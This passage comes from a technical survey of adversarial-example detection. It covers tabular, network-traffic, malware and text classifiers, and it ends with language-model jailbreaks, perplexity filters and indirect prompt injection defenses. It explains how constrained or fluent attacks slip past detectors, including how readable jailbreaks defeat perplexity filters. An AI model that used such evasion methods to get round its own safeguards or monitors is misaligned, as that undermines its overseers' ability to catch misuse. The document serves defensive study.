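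Staying close to natural data can require larger changes. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports running PGD on photographs while keeping the changes either on or off an approximate data manifold. The off-manifold changes were much smaller and looked like faint noise, while one on-manifold attack made a plane resemble a bird by coloring it and shortening its wings. If such an attack goes far enough, the picture actually shows a bird, and the model is correct to classify it as one.

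Researchers disagree about whether on-manifold attacks also succeed less often. Stutz and colleagues, and Kindermans and Staats, found that they do. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones on real image data, even against adversarially trained models. Any study of real photographs has to approximate the manifold, and the disagreement may come from different approximations.

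For network traffic, constraints have sometimes barely lowered an attack's success rate. In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues designed an attack that changes one feature at a time and corrects any conflict with the network protocol as it goes. For example, if the attack switches a connection to a service that runs only over TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and clears the features that TCP does not use. The attack made models label harmful traffic as harmless more than 95% of the time, about as often as it succeeded on images without constraints.

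The attack did far worse than its average in one case. Against one of the models, it succeeded on 99% to 100% of three kinds of harmful traffic but on only 3.99% of a fourth, in which an ordinary user tries to gain full control of a machine. In a harder test, where the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, slightly less than half of the attacks still succeeded.

These figures measure how often the attack fooled the classifier when no detector was in place. The altered records might not have been hard to detect. In nearly all of them, the attack set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, or raised a count of file accesses, because both were associated with harmless traffic in the training data. Each record obeyed the rules, but a sudden rise in chat connections would be easy to notice. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for changes that the attack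 makes often. An attacker could respond by choosing less effective features, but would then have to change more of them.

The same research group reached the opposite conclusion in its experiments with learned rules, where forcing PGD's results to obey the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. This is probably because PGD changed many features first and a separate program tried to repair the record afterward. The repair often failed or produced a record that the model classified correctly. The repair worked almost every time for the attack that changes one feature per step.

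Silva and colleagues saw the same effect from late repairs. One of their image attacks changed the network classifier's answer on 68.8% of records without constraints, but on only 9.4% when their tool made the records valid at the end. The attack designed for tables, which applies the constraints during its search, did far better. Constraints evidently weaken attacks that ignore them until the last step much more than attacks designed around them.

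### Success without detection

An attack has to fool the model and also get past the detector. The share of attempts that do both is

undetected success = S × (1 − D)

where S is the share of attempts that fool the model and D is the share of those successes that the detector flags. Suppose an unconstrained attack fools the model 95% of the time and the detector flags 90% of its successes. Its undetected success is 9.5%. A constrained attack that fools the model only 40% of the time, with 20% of its successes flagged, reaches 32%. The constraint has more than halved the success rate and more than tripled the number of attacks that get through.

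He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) measured both parts in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. Their attack uses a variational autoencoder that compresses each record into 8 or 16 numbers, called the latent code. The attack alters this code until the rebuilt record fools the classifier, while keeping the change to the code small. Because the autoencoder has learned to rebuild ordinary records, its output should resemble them.

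To measure the traces each attack left, He and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance between each attacked record's latent code and those of the training data, and counted records beyond a cut-off as outliers. The table compares the latent attack with PGD on a simple neural network. All figures are percentages, and the undetected success figures are the ones they report.

| Data | PGD: success | PGD: outliers | PGD: undetected | Latent: success | Latent: outliers | Latent: undetected |
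|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing websites** | 96.8 | 100 | 0 | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
| **Forest types** | 95.0 | 100 | 0 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 56.7 |
| **Census incomes** | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| **Pen-drawn digits** | 85.4 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 85.8 |
| **Electricity prices** | 62.6 | 0 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
| **German credit** | 89.5 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |

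The phishing data fit the argument closely. Both attacks nearly always fooled the model, but every PGD record was an outlier, compared with fewer than a fifth of the latent attack's records. The census data show a trade-off, as the latent attack had about half PGD's success rate but twice its rate of undetected success.

PGD produced no outliers on the electricity data, so unconstrained attacks do not always leave many traces. The latent attack did better there only because it fooled the model more often. It mostly failed on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records, too few to train the autoencoder well. The reconstructed records had the wrong value for about a quarter of the categorical features.

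Working in the latent space did not by itself prevent outliers. When He and colleagues ran PGD on the latent codes of the phishing data, it succeeded 93.0% of the time but produced 77.4% outliers. The latent attack did better partly because it searched for small alterations. Ordinary PGD does not try to minimize its alterations, and it had a large budget, which He and colleagues describe as half of each feature's range. A smaller budget might have produced fewer outliers.

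The outlier test also favors the latent attack, because it looks for unusual codes in the latent space of an autoencoder, and the attack uses the same kind of model to keep its codes close to the originals. A detector that examines the records themselves might find traces that don't show up in the codes. For example, the method doesn't force the debt-to-income ratio in a rebuilt loan record to match the record's debt and income. If the autoencoder produced an income of 4,100, debt payments of 1,500 and a ratio of 0.35, the latent code could look normal, but a rule check would reject the record because the ratio should be 0.37.

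The way undetected success is calculated adds a smaller uncertainty. He and colleagues multiply the success rate by the share of all attacked records that are not outliers, including records that failed to fool the model. The result is exact only if outliers are equally common among successful and failed attacks. For the latent attack on the census data, the true figure could be anywhere from 34.5% to 51.0%, still well above PGD's maximum of 21.8%.

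The cut-off may be wrong. For normally distributed codes, the test should compare the squared distance with the 95% value of a chi-squared distribution, but the published formula uses the distance without squaring it. With 8 latent numbers, as in the electricity data, this would raise the cut-off on the distance from 3.9 to 15.5. This may be only a misprint, but a correct cut-off should flag about 5% of ordinary records, and the test flagged none of the 500 electricity records that PGD had altered. If the experiments used the printed formula, both attacks left more outliers than the table shows.

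## Detection results for tables, network traffic and malware

He and colleagues tested whether altered records looked unusual compared with the training data as a whole. That test can miss a record that is ordinary overall but unusual for the answer the model gave. Suppose a loan applicant with several missed payments reports a higher income, and the bank's model approves the loan. The record looks ordinary among all applications because many applicants have missed payments, but it looks unusual among approved applications if few of those applicants have.

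In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) trained a separate detector for each class, using only unaltered records of that class. They then scored each altered record with the detector for the class the model had predicted. The method relies on the attack leaving enough of the record unchanged that it still resembles its original class.

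### Detectors for each predicted class

The experiments used three datasets: Twitter users labeled as hateful or not, intensive care patients who survived or died, and video streams of high or low resolution. The attacker could change 109 of a Twitter user's 115 features, 45 of a patient's 74, and 9 of a video stream's 23. Every altered value had to be of the right type and within the allowed range. Four of the patient features are calculated from others in ways an attacker could not reproduce, so a regression model supplied plausible values for them after each change.

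Itzhakev and colleagues compared two kinds of detector, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature and counts how many splits it takes to separate a record from the rest. Unusual records take fewer splits. The autoencoder flagged a record if its reconstruction error was more than two standard deviations above the average for its class. The autoencoder's false positive rate was between 0.07% and 4.99%, depending on the dataset and class, and the team set the isolation forest to match that rate.

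None of the attackers knew about the detectors. The boundary and HopSkipJump attacks repeatedly queried the model to bring an altered record closer to the original. The transfer attacks altered a record to fool a substitute neural network, then submitted it to the real model once. They chose which features to alter at random or by their importance to a model. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that each detector flagged, with ranges across the four attacked models.

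| Attack | Twitter users | Intensive care patients | Video streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boundary** | Forest 100, autoencoder 50 | Forest 95–97, autoencoder 50–78 | At most about 25 |
| **HopSkipJump** | About 50 on two models, less on the others | Forest 20–30, autoencoder rarely above 15 | Slightly lower than boundary |
| **Transfer, random features** | Forest 14–29, autoencoder 20–40 | Forest 50–65, autoencoder low | Close to 0 |
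| **Transfer, important features** | From almost 0 to 25 | Below 30 | Close to 0 |

The autoencoder scored 50% on the Twitter data, catching all the boundary attack's records in one class and none in the other.

The number of altered features seems to have affected detection more than whether an attack obeyed the constraints, since the boundary attack obeyed the same constraints as the others and was still detected. On the Twitter data, the two query-based attacks changed about 103 features per record, while the transfer attacks changed about 7. A transfer attack guided by a random forest's feature importance fooled one of the Twitter models 85.7% of the time, and the detectors flagged at most a quarter of its successes, so at least 64% of its attempts fooled the model undetected. Every boundary attack on the same model succeeded, but the isolation forest flagged all of them.

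Detection was worst on the video data, where the attacker had the fewest features to work with. This fits the argument that constraints remove traces, but it is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in many other ways and Itzhakev and colleagues did not run the attacks without constraints. They had also removed outliers and dropped features more than 90% correlated with another, which may have discarded some of the relations an attack would disturb.

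Even detectors with good results would produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. On the patient data, the isolation forest caught about 96% of boundary attacks at a false positive rate of about 3%. If 1% of records were attacks, about 24% of its alarms would be for actual attacks. For HopSkipJump attacks, of which it caught 25%, the figure would be about 8%.

### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

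A record can have ordinary values but lead the model to its answer in an unusual way. To detect such records, Itzhakev and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's answer. For each class, they recorded the smallest and largest contribution of each feature among the training records, then flagged any altered record with a contribution outside those ranges.

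This sometimes exposed attacks that the other detectors missed. Checking feature values caught almost none of one transfer attack on the video data, but 90% of the attack's successes against one model had an unusual contribution. Against another model, the same attack produced them only 0.6% of the time.

SHAP was also the only signal for which the team compared class-specific detection with detection against all the data. On a random forest that classified video streams, the detector caught none of the boundary or HopSkipJump attacks when it used one range for all classes, but it caught 67% of the boundary attacks and 88% of the HopSkipJump attacks when it used a separate range for each class. The class-specific version did better in most of the 84 comparisons but worse in nine. Those nine results are odd, because a range for one class should fit inside the range for all classes and so flag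 at least as many inputs. The two versions may have differed in some other way.

The paper gives no false positive rate for the SHAP detector, and it could be high. The Twitter data contain 544 hateful users, of whom about 408 were in the training set. If contributions vary continuously, a new user from the same source has a 2 in 409 chance of falling outside the training range for a given feature. With 115 features, the chance of falling outside at least one range could be as high as 56%, in which case a detection rate of 60% or 70% would not be far above the false positive rate.

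### Detectors trained on attacked traffic

Network intrusion detectors classify connections as harmless or malicious, usually from summary features such as duration and number of packets. *TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022) adds a second detector that tries to recognize connections altered to fool the first. *TAD* builds its detectors by copying the intrusion detector's layers, adding new ones and retraining the whole copy, whereas the detector of Metzen and colleagues relied on a frozen classifier. In a test with FGSM, retraining the copied layers instead of freezing them raised the detection rate from about 85% to about 97%.

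The attacks left the protocol, service and flags unchanged and altered the other features by at most 10%. They changed the features directly, without producing real traffic, and Debicha and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not be fully realistic. The attacker knew everything about the intrusion detector but nothing about the added detectors. The study did not compare these attacks with unconstrained ones.

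The best design divided the features into groups, gave each group its own detector, and combined the detectors' outputs with the Dempster-Shafer rule, a method of pooling evidence that accounts for each detector's uncertainty. The table shows this design's results, in percent, on NSL-KDD, an older standard dataset of network connections.

| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
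| **FGSM** | 99.9 | 95.4 | 51.0 | 86.8 |
| **PGD** | 93.5 | 99.1 | 51.1 | 79.2 |
| **Carlini-Wagner** | 61.4 | 54.3 | 93.1 | 80.0 |
| **DeepFool** | 80.8 | 72.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| **All four** | 98.2 | 99.8 | 88.9 | 99.7 |

Debicha and colleagues call these figures detection rates and define them as recall, but they behave like accuracy. Half of each test set was clean, and a detector that labeled almost everything clean got about 50%. On such a test set

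accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

so an accuracy of 51% means that the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by only two percentage points. A detector trained on FGSM or PGD was therefore almost useless against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Training on a harder attack sometimes helped more. On CIC-IDS2017, a newer traffic dataset, the detector trained on Carlini-Wagner was at least 89% accurate against all four attacks. On NSL-KDD, the same training gave only 54% accuracy against PGD. A defender could not have predicted which result they would get.

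Some individual detectors scored close to 50% on almost every attack. Debicha and colleagues suggest that the attacks rarely changed the features those detectors received. An attacker restricted to a few features would leave more detectors near 50%, and a simple majority vote would then tend to overrule the ones that detected the attack. On NSL-KDD, majority voting averaged 65% or less for every detector trained on a single attack, compared with 73% to 82% for the Dempster-Shafer rule.

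The paper doesn't report false positive rates. On a test set that mixed all four attacks, the detector trained on all four was 96.2% accurate, so its false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 7.6%. If 1% of connections were attacks, its precision could be as low as 12%.

### An attacker with three features

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) studied networks of connected devices, such as sensors and household appliances, and imposed tighter constraints on the attacker. The attacker could change only a connection's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent, and any features computed from these had to change to match. For example, if a connection with 10 packets lasts 2.5 seconds instead of 2, its rate must fall from 5 packets per second to 4.

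The attacker had no access to the defender's model, so the attack used a substitute trained on similar data. The attack made each malicious connection more like the average harmless one until the substitute classified it as harmless. Connection durations mostly changed by about a second or less. On one dataset, the share of flooding attacks that an intrusion detector caught fell from 100% to 14%.

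The defense filters traffic before it reaches the intrusion detector. It consists of 13 small detectors, one for each feature, trained on clean traffic and on traffic altered by this same attack. Each produces a probability that the connection is adversarial. The simpler way of combining them, which the paper calls Bayesian fusion, amounts to a weighted average:

P = Σ w_i P_i / Σ w_i

where P_i is the probability from detector i and w_i is its weight. The table shows average detection rates, in percent, over attacks made with four different substitutes.

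| Intrusion detector | No added defense | Bayesian fusion | Dempster-Shafer fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearest neighbors** | 49 | 68 | 68 |
| **Random forest** | 53 | 67 | 70 |
| **Decision tree** | 52 | 60 | 63 |
| **XGBoost** | 64 | 70 | 74 |

These gains are modest for a defense trained on the attack, especially since the attacker didn't know about the defense. In one case, Bayesian fusion lowered the decision tree's detection rate from 50% to 39%.

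Part of the weakness may come from giving each detector only one feature. A detector that receives only the duration cannot detect that a duration is unusual for the number of packets, and averaging 13 such detectors does not recover that information. This design would also miss the loan record in which only the combination of higher income and lower debt was unusual.

Each detector's weight depends only on its recall, so a detector that flags every connection would get the largest weight because its recall is 100%. Debicha and colleagues say the defense preserves performance on clean traffic because it doesn't change the intrusion detector. But a filter in front of the intrusion detector can still block harmless connections, and the paper gives no false positive rate for it. The paper also doesn't test the defense on unconstrained attacks.

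### The same attacks with and without constraints

*Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) tested intrusion detectors against both constrained and unconstrained attacks. It did not include a separate detector for adversarial inputs, so its results show only how constraints affect an attack's success and how well retraining counters it.

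The constraints kept the protocol, service and connection state fixed, limited the other features to valid values and preserved relations between features. For example, one field that counts down as a packet crosses the network cannot exceed 255. A further constraint kept the average and spread of each altered feature close to their original values, so the altered traffic had to be statistically typical as well as valid.

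The table shows how often each attack made the model err, in percent. The first two attacks targeted a neural network and had access to its parameters. ZOO targeted a decision tree and used only its outputs.

| Attack | Dataset | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepFool** | UNSW-NB15 | Almost 100 | Almost 0 |
| **DeepFool** | IoT-23 | 95 | 34 |
| **Carlini-Wagner** | UNSW-NB15 | 99 | 42 |
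| **ZOO** | UNSW-NB15 | About 20 | About 20 |

DeepFool did far worse than the constrained attack by Sheatsley and colleagues, probably because of when the records were corrected. Sheatsley and colleagues corrected each record during the search, while Alhussien and colleagues ran DeepFool first and corrected its output afterward. DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, so even a small correction can push a record back across it.

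After the repair, only 81% of DeepFool's altered records and 76% of Carlini-Wagner's were valid, so some of the attacks that still succeeded may have used impossible traffic. All of ZOO's altered records were valid, up from 75% before the repair.

Alhussien and colleagues then retrained the neural network on attacked traffic. When the training and test attacks were of the same type, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 99% to 7% without constraints and from 42% to 9% with them. When the types differed, unconstrained success fell from 99.3% to 33%, but constrained success fell only from 47.7% to 45%, which left the constrained attack more effective than the unconstrained one.

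This result applies to attacks that aim for any error. Training on constrained examples helped more against attacks that only tried to pass malicious traffic off as harmless. The study therefore suggests that constraints sometimes make an attack harder to learn from.

*On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi et al., 2022) examines a related question, whether training a classifier on unrealistic adversarial examples protects it from realistic ones. This would help defenders because unrealistic examples are usually much easier to produce. In experiments on text classification, botnet traffic and malware, the unrealistic examples sometimes worked as well as realistic ones and sometimes gave only limited improvement.

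Although this evidence is about training classifiers rather than detecting adversarial inputs, it gives a reason to doubt that a detector trained on unconstrained attacks, which are easy to generate, will recognize constrained ones.

### How natural altered traffic looks

Even a record with consistent features may not correspond to any real sequence of packets. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by altering a connection one packet at a time and computing the features from the result. The attack can pad packets, change the time between them and add flags, but it cannot remove content because the malicious traffic has to keep working. The attacker can query the intrusion detector but doesn't know its features or parameters.

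The attack got an average of 93% of previously detected traffic past six types of intrusion detector. It was least successful, at 87%, with traffic meant to tie up a server by sending data very slowly. Padding the packets raises the data rate, which works against that purpose.

You et al. measured realism with an "anomaly score", the relative difference between altered traffic and the original malicious traffic. For password-guessing attacks against a neural network, packet lengths differed from the originals by an average of 43%, the time between packets by 26% and the traffic rate by 47%. For one kind of random probing, the rate differed by only 5%.

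This score helps show whether an attack still works, but it doesn't measure how easily a detector could find the attack. A detector looks for differences from ordinary traffic, and the original malicious traffic may already be very different from ordinary traffic. Altered traffic could therefore have a low anomaly score and still be easy to detect, or have a high score because it has become more like ordinary traffic. You et al. did not test a detector for adversarial inputs, so the 93% success rate applies only to intrusion detectors.

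The 2026 attack by Debicha and colleagues moves traffic toward the ordinary average, which should make each connection less conspicuous. But if many altered connections move toward the same point, they may vary less than ordinary connections do, and a test on batches of traffic might detect this.

### Malware that still works

Attackers who can only add code to a program still have a lot of freedom, as the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues showed.

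PAD, a defense that Deqiang Li and colleagues published in 2023, combines a hardened malware detector with a second model that measures how far an app seems to have been altered. They trained both models together on a mixture of attacks. On two collections of Android apps, PAD detected more than 83% of altered malware under each of 27 attacks, including some designed with knowledge of the defense. Accuracy on unaltered apps fell by less than 2.2 percentage points.

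These results are much better than those for network traffic, but the tasks differ. PAD succeeds if it stops a malicious app for any reason, even without establishing that someone altered the app to fool a model. This goal is sensible when attackers alter only harmful programs and few harmless apps look altered.

A loss of accuracy does not show how many harmless apps are wrongly flagged, because accuracy combines missed malware with false alarms and depends on the share of malware in the test set. Suppose a store checks 100,000 apps, of which 1% are malicious, and the defense adds two percentage points to the false positive rate. The store would get 1,980 extra false alarms, about twice the number of malicious apps. The same loss of accuracy would be less troublesome if it came from missing a few more malicious apps.

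### Alarms caused by ordinary change

A detector's false positive rate can also rise after deployment because conditions change, which is called concept drift. Strictly, the term means a change in how inputs relate to labels, as when a permission that only malware used to request becomes common in harmless apps. Many researchers also use it for any change in the inputs over time. New software, a firmware update or a new kind of customer can make ordinary inputs look unfamiliar.

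Suppose a network's detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and that 1% of connections are attacks. About 15% of its alarms are right. Then a popular app changes how it sends data. It accounts for 10% of harmless connections, and the detector flags 60% of them. The overall false positive rate becomes

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

and only about 8% of alarms are now right. Precision has almost halved, although the attackers have done nothing new.

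A new malware family can be out of distribution without being adversarial. It may look unlike anything in the training data because its developers wrote it from scratch, without trying to fool a particular model. An alarm is still useful because the program is harmful. In their phishing study, Apruzzese and colleagues likewise found that most of the uncertain pages in real traffic were unfamiliar and few were adversarial.

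An alarm is therefore evidence that an input is unusual, but weak evidence that somebody intended to fool the model. The pattern of alarms can help distinguish an attack from other causes, such as a firmware update. An update should affect many devices of the same type at about the same time, including ones with no other signs of trouble. An attack is more likely to come from a few sources, although attackers who control many devices could imitate an update.

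A defender needs to know whether flagged inputs come from drift or an attack, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain the detector on recent data. If those data include unidentified attacks, retraining can make the detector accept them, so someone has to check at least a sample of the flagged inputs first.

Most tests of detectors provide little evidence of how they perform under drift. Itzhakev and colleagues, for example, took their training and test records from the same collections, as did Debicha and colleagues in their 2026 study. A false positive rate measured this way applies to the data the detector was built for, so a defender would have to keep measuring it on new traffic to know whether it still holds.

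## Detection in text and language-model prompts

An attacker who alters a film review to fool a classifier usually has to keep it grammatical and preserve its meaning. Software can check exactly whether a debt-to-income ratio equals debt divided by income, but it can only estimate whether two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers therefore have to ask people whether the meaning has changed, or calibrate software against people's answers.

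### Whether altered text keeps its meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). Neither attack reached 4; TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic algorithm 2.70. In one example, TextFooler turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one, and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. The new answer is arguably right, in which case the altered review is not adversarial.

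Morris and colleagues used grammar-checking software to compare altered texts with their originals. The software found more errors in the altered version for 50% of the texts produced by TextFooler and 32% of those produced by the genetic algorithm. People shown a mix of real sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler could tell which were which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

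The team then tightened TextFooler's constraints. The new version accepted only closer synonyms, required the whole sentence to stay closer to the original, and rejected changes that added grammatical errors. The average meaning rating rose to about 4, and people's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 59%. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

The requirement to preserve meaning limited the attacks most. Dropping the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two percentage points, while dropping the requirement for close synonyms raised it to between 53% and 87%. Under the same tight constraints, the genetic algorithm's search made about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's but succeeded only slightly more often, 12.0% of the time compared with 10.6%. Both searches only swap individual words, so the result is weak evidence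 about attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

A larger study found that some attacks preserve meaning better than others. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed reviews altered by nine attacks to 378 people. For four of the attacks, people recognized the original sentiment about as often as in unaltered reviews. For two others, they were right only 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

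The participants also suspected that a computer had altered the text in 60% of the attacked reviews (their true positive rate as detectors) and 21% of the originals (their false positive rate). Their suspicion depended heavily on how clear they found the text. They suspected only 25.5% of the attacked reviews that they rated "very clear", not much more than the 21% of originals.

### Detecting replaced words

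Synonym attacks tend to choose rare words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that on film reviews, the words one attack inserted were on average about 16 times rarer than those it removed. Their detector replaces each rare word in a text X with a more common word of similar meaning, which gives a new text X'. If y is the classifier's answer for X, the detector flags X when

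p(y | X) − p(y | X') > γ

where γ is the threshold. In one example, an attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". The classifier called the altered review negative with a probability of 56.3%. The detector changed the two odd words back to "smart" and "sweet", the probability of "negative" fell to about 0.1%, and the difference of 0.56 exposed the attack.

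The method caught between 57% and 92% of attacks on the language model RoBERTa, at a false positive rate of 9% to 11%. An attacker could try to evade it by using only replacement words as common as the originals. In preliminary experiments, this restriction made the attacks much less successful because it left fewer words to choose from.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, instead measured density in the classifier's internal features. Their method needs no attacked examples. It reduces the features to the 100 directions in which they vary most, then fits a normal distribution to each class, as the Mahalanobis score does, but ignores outliers when estimating it.

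The table shows the percentage of attacks on film reviews that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%. The classifier was BERT, an older language model. BAE and PWWS are also word-replacement attacks, and the last column covers the tightened version of TextFooler.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Tightened TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word frequency** | 84.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 72.6 |
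| **Density, ordinary estimate** | 86.3 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 88.3 |
| **Density, Yoo and colleagues** | 96.6 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 98.8 |

The two versions of TextFooler use the same search, so comparing them is an unusually direct test of how constraints affect detection. Tighter constraints weakened the word-frequency detector, as expected if the attack could no longer use odd words, but did not weaken the density detectors. Even a fluent attack has to change the internal features, and an attack with few words to choose from may end up just past the class boundary, where density is low.

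The density detector was worse at catching attacks that went further past the decision boundary, with its AUROC falling from 0.977 to 0.947 on BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 on RoBERTa. The word-frequency detector did better on these attacks because they replaced more words. Yoo and colleagues also found that an attacker with full access to the model could evade the density detector, but the altered text had more grammatical errors and larger changes in meaning.

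Tightening the constraints also seems to let fewer attacks on film reviews through undetected. Morris and colleagues reported that TextFooler's success rate on these reviews fell from 85% to 14%. Multiplying these rates by the share of attacks that the word-frequency detector missed suggests that about 13% of attacks succeeded undetected before the tightening and 4% after it. For the density detector of Yoo and colleagues, the figures are about 3% and 0.2%. These estimates are rough because they combine two studies. They differ from the results for phishing websites, where the less conspicuous attack got through far more often.

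Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, looked for words with an unusually strong influence on the answer. They masked each word i in turn and computed

WDR_i = z_y − max_{k ≠ y} z_k

where y is the classifier's answer for the full text and the logits z are those for the text without word i. A negative score means that masking the word changes the answer. In one altered review, "worst trash" had become "tough trash", and the classifier labeled the review positive. Masking "tough" gave a score of −3.64, so the answer went back to negative. Masking "worst" in the original gave 3.43, so the answer stayed the same.

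A second classifier, trained on one attack, learned to recognize suspicious lists of these scores and also worked well on attacks it had not seen. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92% on the training attack and between 88% and 94% on three others. It did worse on a collection of short reviews, scoring between 69% and 76%. It still caught most attacks there, but it raised too many false alarms. A single word often determines the sentiment of a short review, even one that has not been attacked. The density detector also did poorly on short reviews, catching between 48% and 66% of attacks on BERT.

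Most of the attacks in these tests were not very fluent. Mosca and colleagues used four attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues later tested on people, who found between 51% and 66% of the resulting texts suspicious. Only Yoo and colleagues included an attack with tightened constraints. Their results would also mean many false alarms in practice. If 1% of reviews were attacks and a detector caught 99% of them at a false positive rate of 10%, about 9% of the reviews it flagged would be attacks.

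### Perplexity

People can also attack language models through their prompts. The best-known examples are jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody normally reads a prompt before the model does, so the attacker has little reason to make changes to it invisible. A jailbreak can even contain a string of nonsense.

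A common way to detect such strings is to measure perplexity. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, so the perplexity is 0.004^(−1/4), or about 4. The text would have the same perplexity if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If the third token's probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would be about 22.

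A perplexity filter flags a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It is in effect an OOD detector, because perplexity is high when a text is improbable under a model of ordinary text, regardless of who wrote it or why. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows that perplexity has little to do with meaning. The language model GPT-2 gave "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and the misspelled "This film is goodd" 1,045.

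Like any detector that relies on density alone, the filter works as if OOD inputs were spread evenly across all possible inputs. This is roughly true of nonsense, in which almost any token can follow any other, but badly wrong for a fluent attack, whose tokens follow one another much as they do in ordinary text.

Jain and colleagues tested a filter against automatically generated nonsense strings attached to harmful requests. On each of five language models, at most 1% of the attacks passed. The filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, ranging from 3% to 11% across the models.

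Jain and colleagues also tried computing perplexity separately for each stretch of ten tokens, which helps when a long prompt contains a short string of nonsense. For example, 90 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 10 nonsense tokens with a perplexity of 22,000 have a combined perplexity of only about 40. This filter flagged 9% of ordinary instructions on average. They consider it untenable to reject that many harmless prompts, but suggest that flagged prompts could go to another defense instead.

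The filter works much less well on fluent attacks:

- In the film review tests by Yoo and colleagues, perplexity caught 49% of TextFooler's attacks but only 25% of those from the tightened version, at a false positive rate of 10%.
- *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests on Google's Gemini models, with attacks hidden in emails that the model retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.
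- Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, found that perplexity had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53 on a set of hand-written jailbreaks, which is no better than guessing.

A perplexity filter forces attackers to write fluently, which people who write attacks by hand already do. Jain and colleagues found that the automatic attack methods of 2023 often became ineffective when they also had to keep perplexity low, but cautioned that better methods might overcome this.

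### Three questions about a prompt

A prompt filter can check whether the text is unusual, whether somebody has manipulated it to change the model's behavior, or whether the request is harmful, and the answers often differ for the same prompt.

| Prompt | Unusual text | Manipulated | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A page of code with a request to find the bug** | Often | No | No |
| **A plainly worded request for help with a crime** | No | No | Yes |
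| **A harmful request with a nonsense string attached** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A fluent jailbreak** | No | Yes | Yes |

Perplexity measures only how unusual a text is. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so their filter let all of those requests through by design. This is not a fault if the model itself refuses such requests. But a company's estimate of how well such a filter works would depend on its test inputs, ranging from useless on plain harmful requests to nearly perfect on nonsense strings.

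### Signs of manipulation inside the model

Chen and colleagues propose detecting jailbreaks from the language model's confidence in the first token of its answer. They argue that a jailbreak pushes the model toward both refusing and complying, which should make it less certain of that token. This is again softmax confidence, computed over possible next tokens instead of classes.

The raw signal was unreliable. On one model, its AUROC was 0.05 against an automatic attack that produces readable text, so the model was almost always more confident on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts. Chen and colleagues adjusted the signal by putting a short encouraging instruction before every prompt, which tended to raise confidence more on ordinary prompts than on jailbreaks. They also divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax.

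If a detector treats low softmax confidence as suspicious, temperature can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. Suppose one prompt gives logits of 10, 9 and 1 for three possible tokens, and another gives 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the top softmax values are 0.73 and 0.79, so the first prompt looks more suspicious. At a temperature of 2, the values are 0.62 and 0.58, so the second prompt looks more suspicious.

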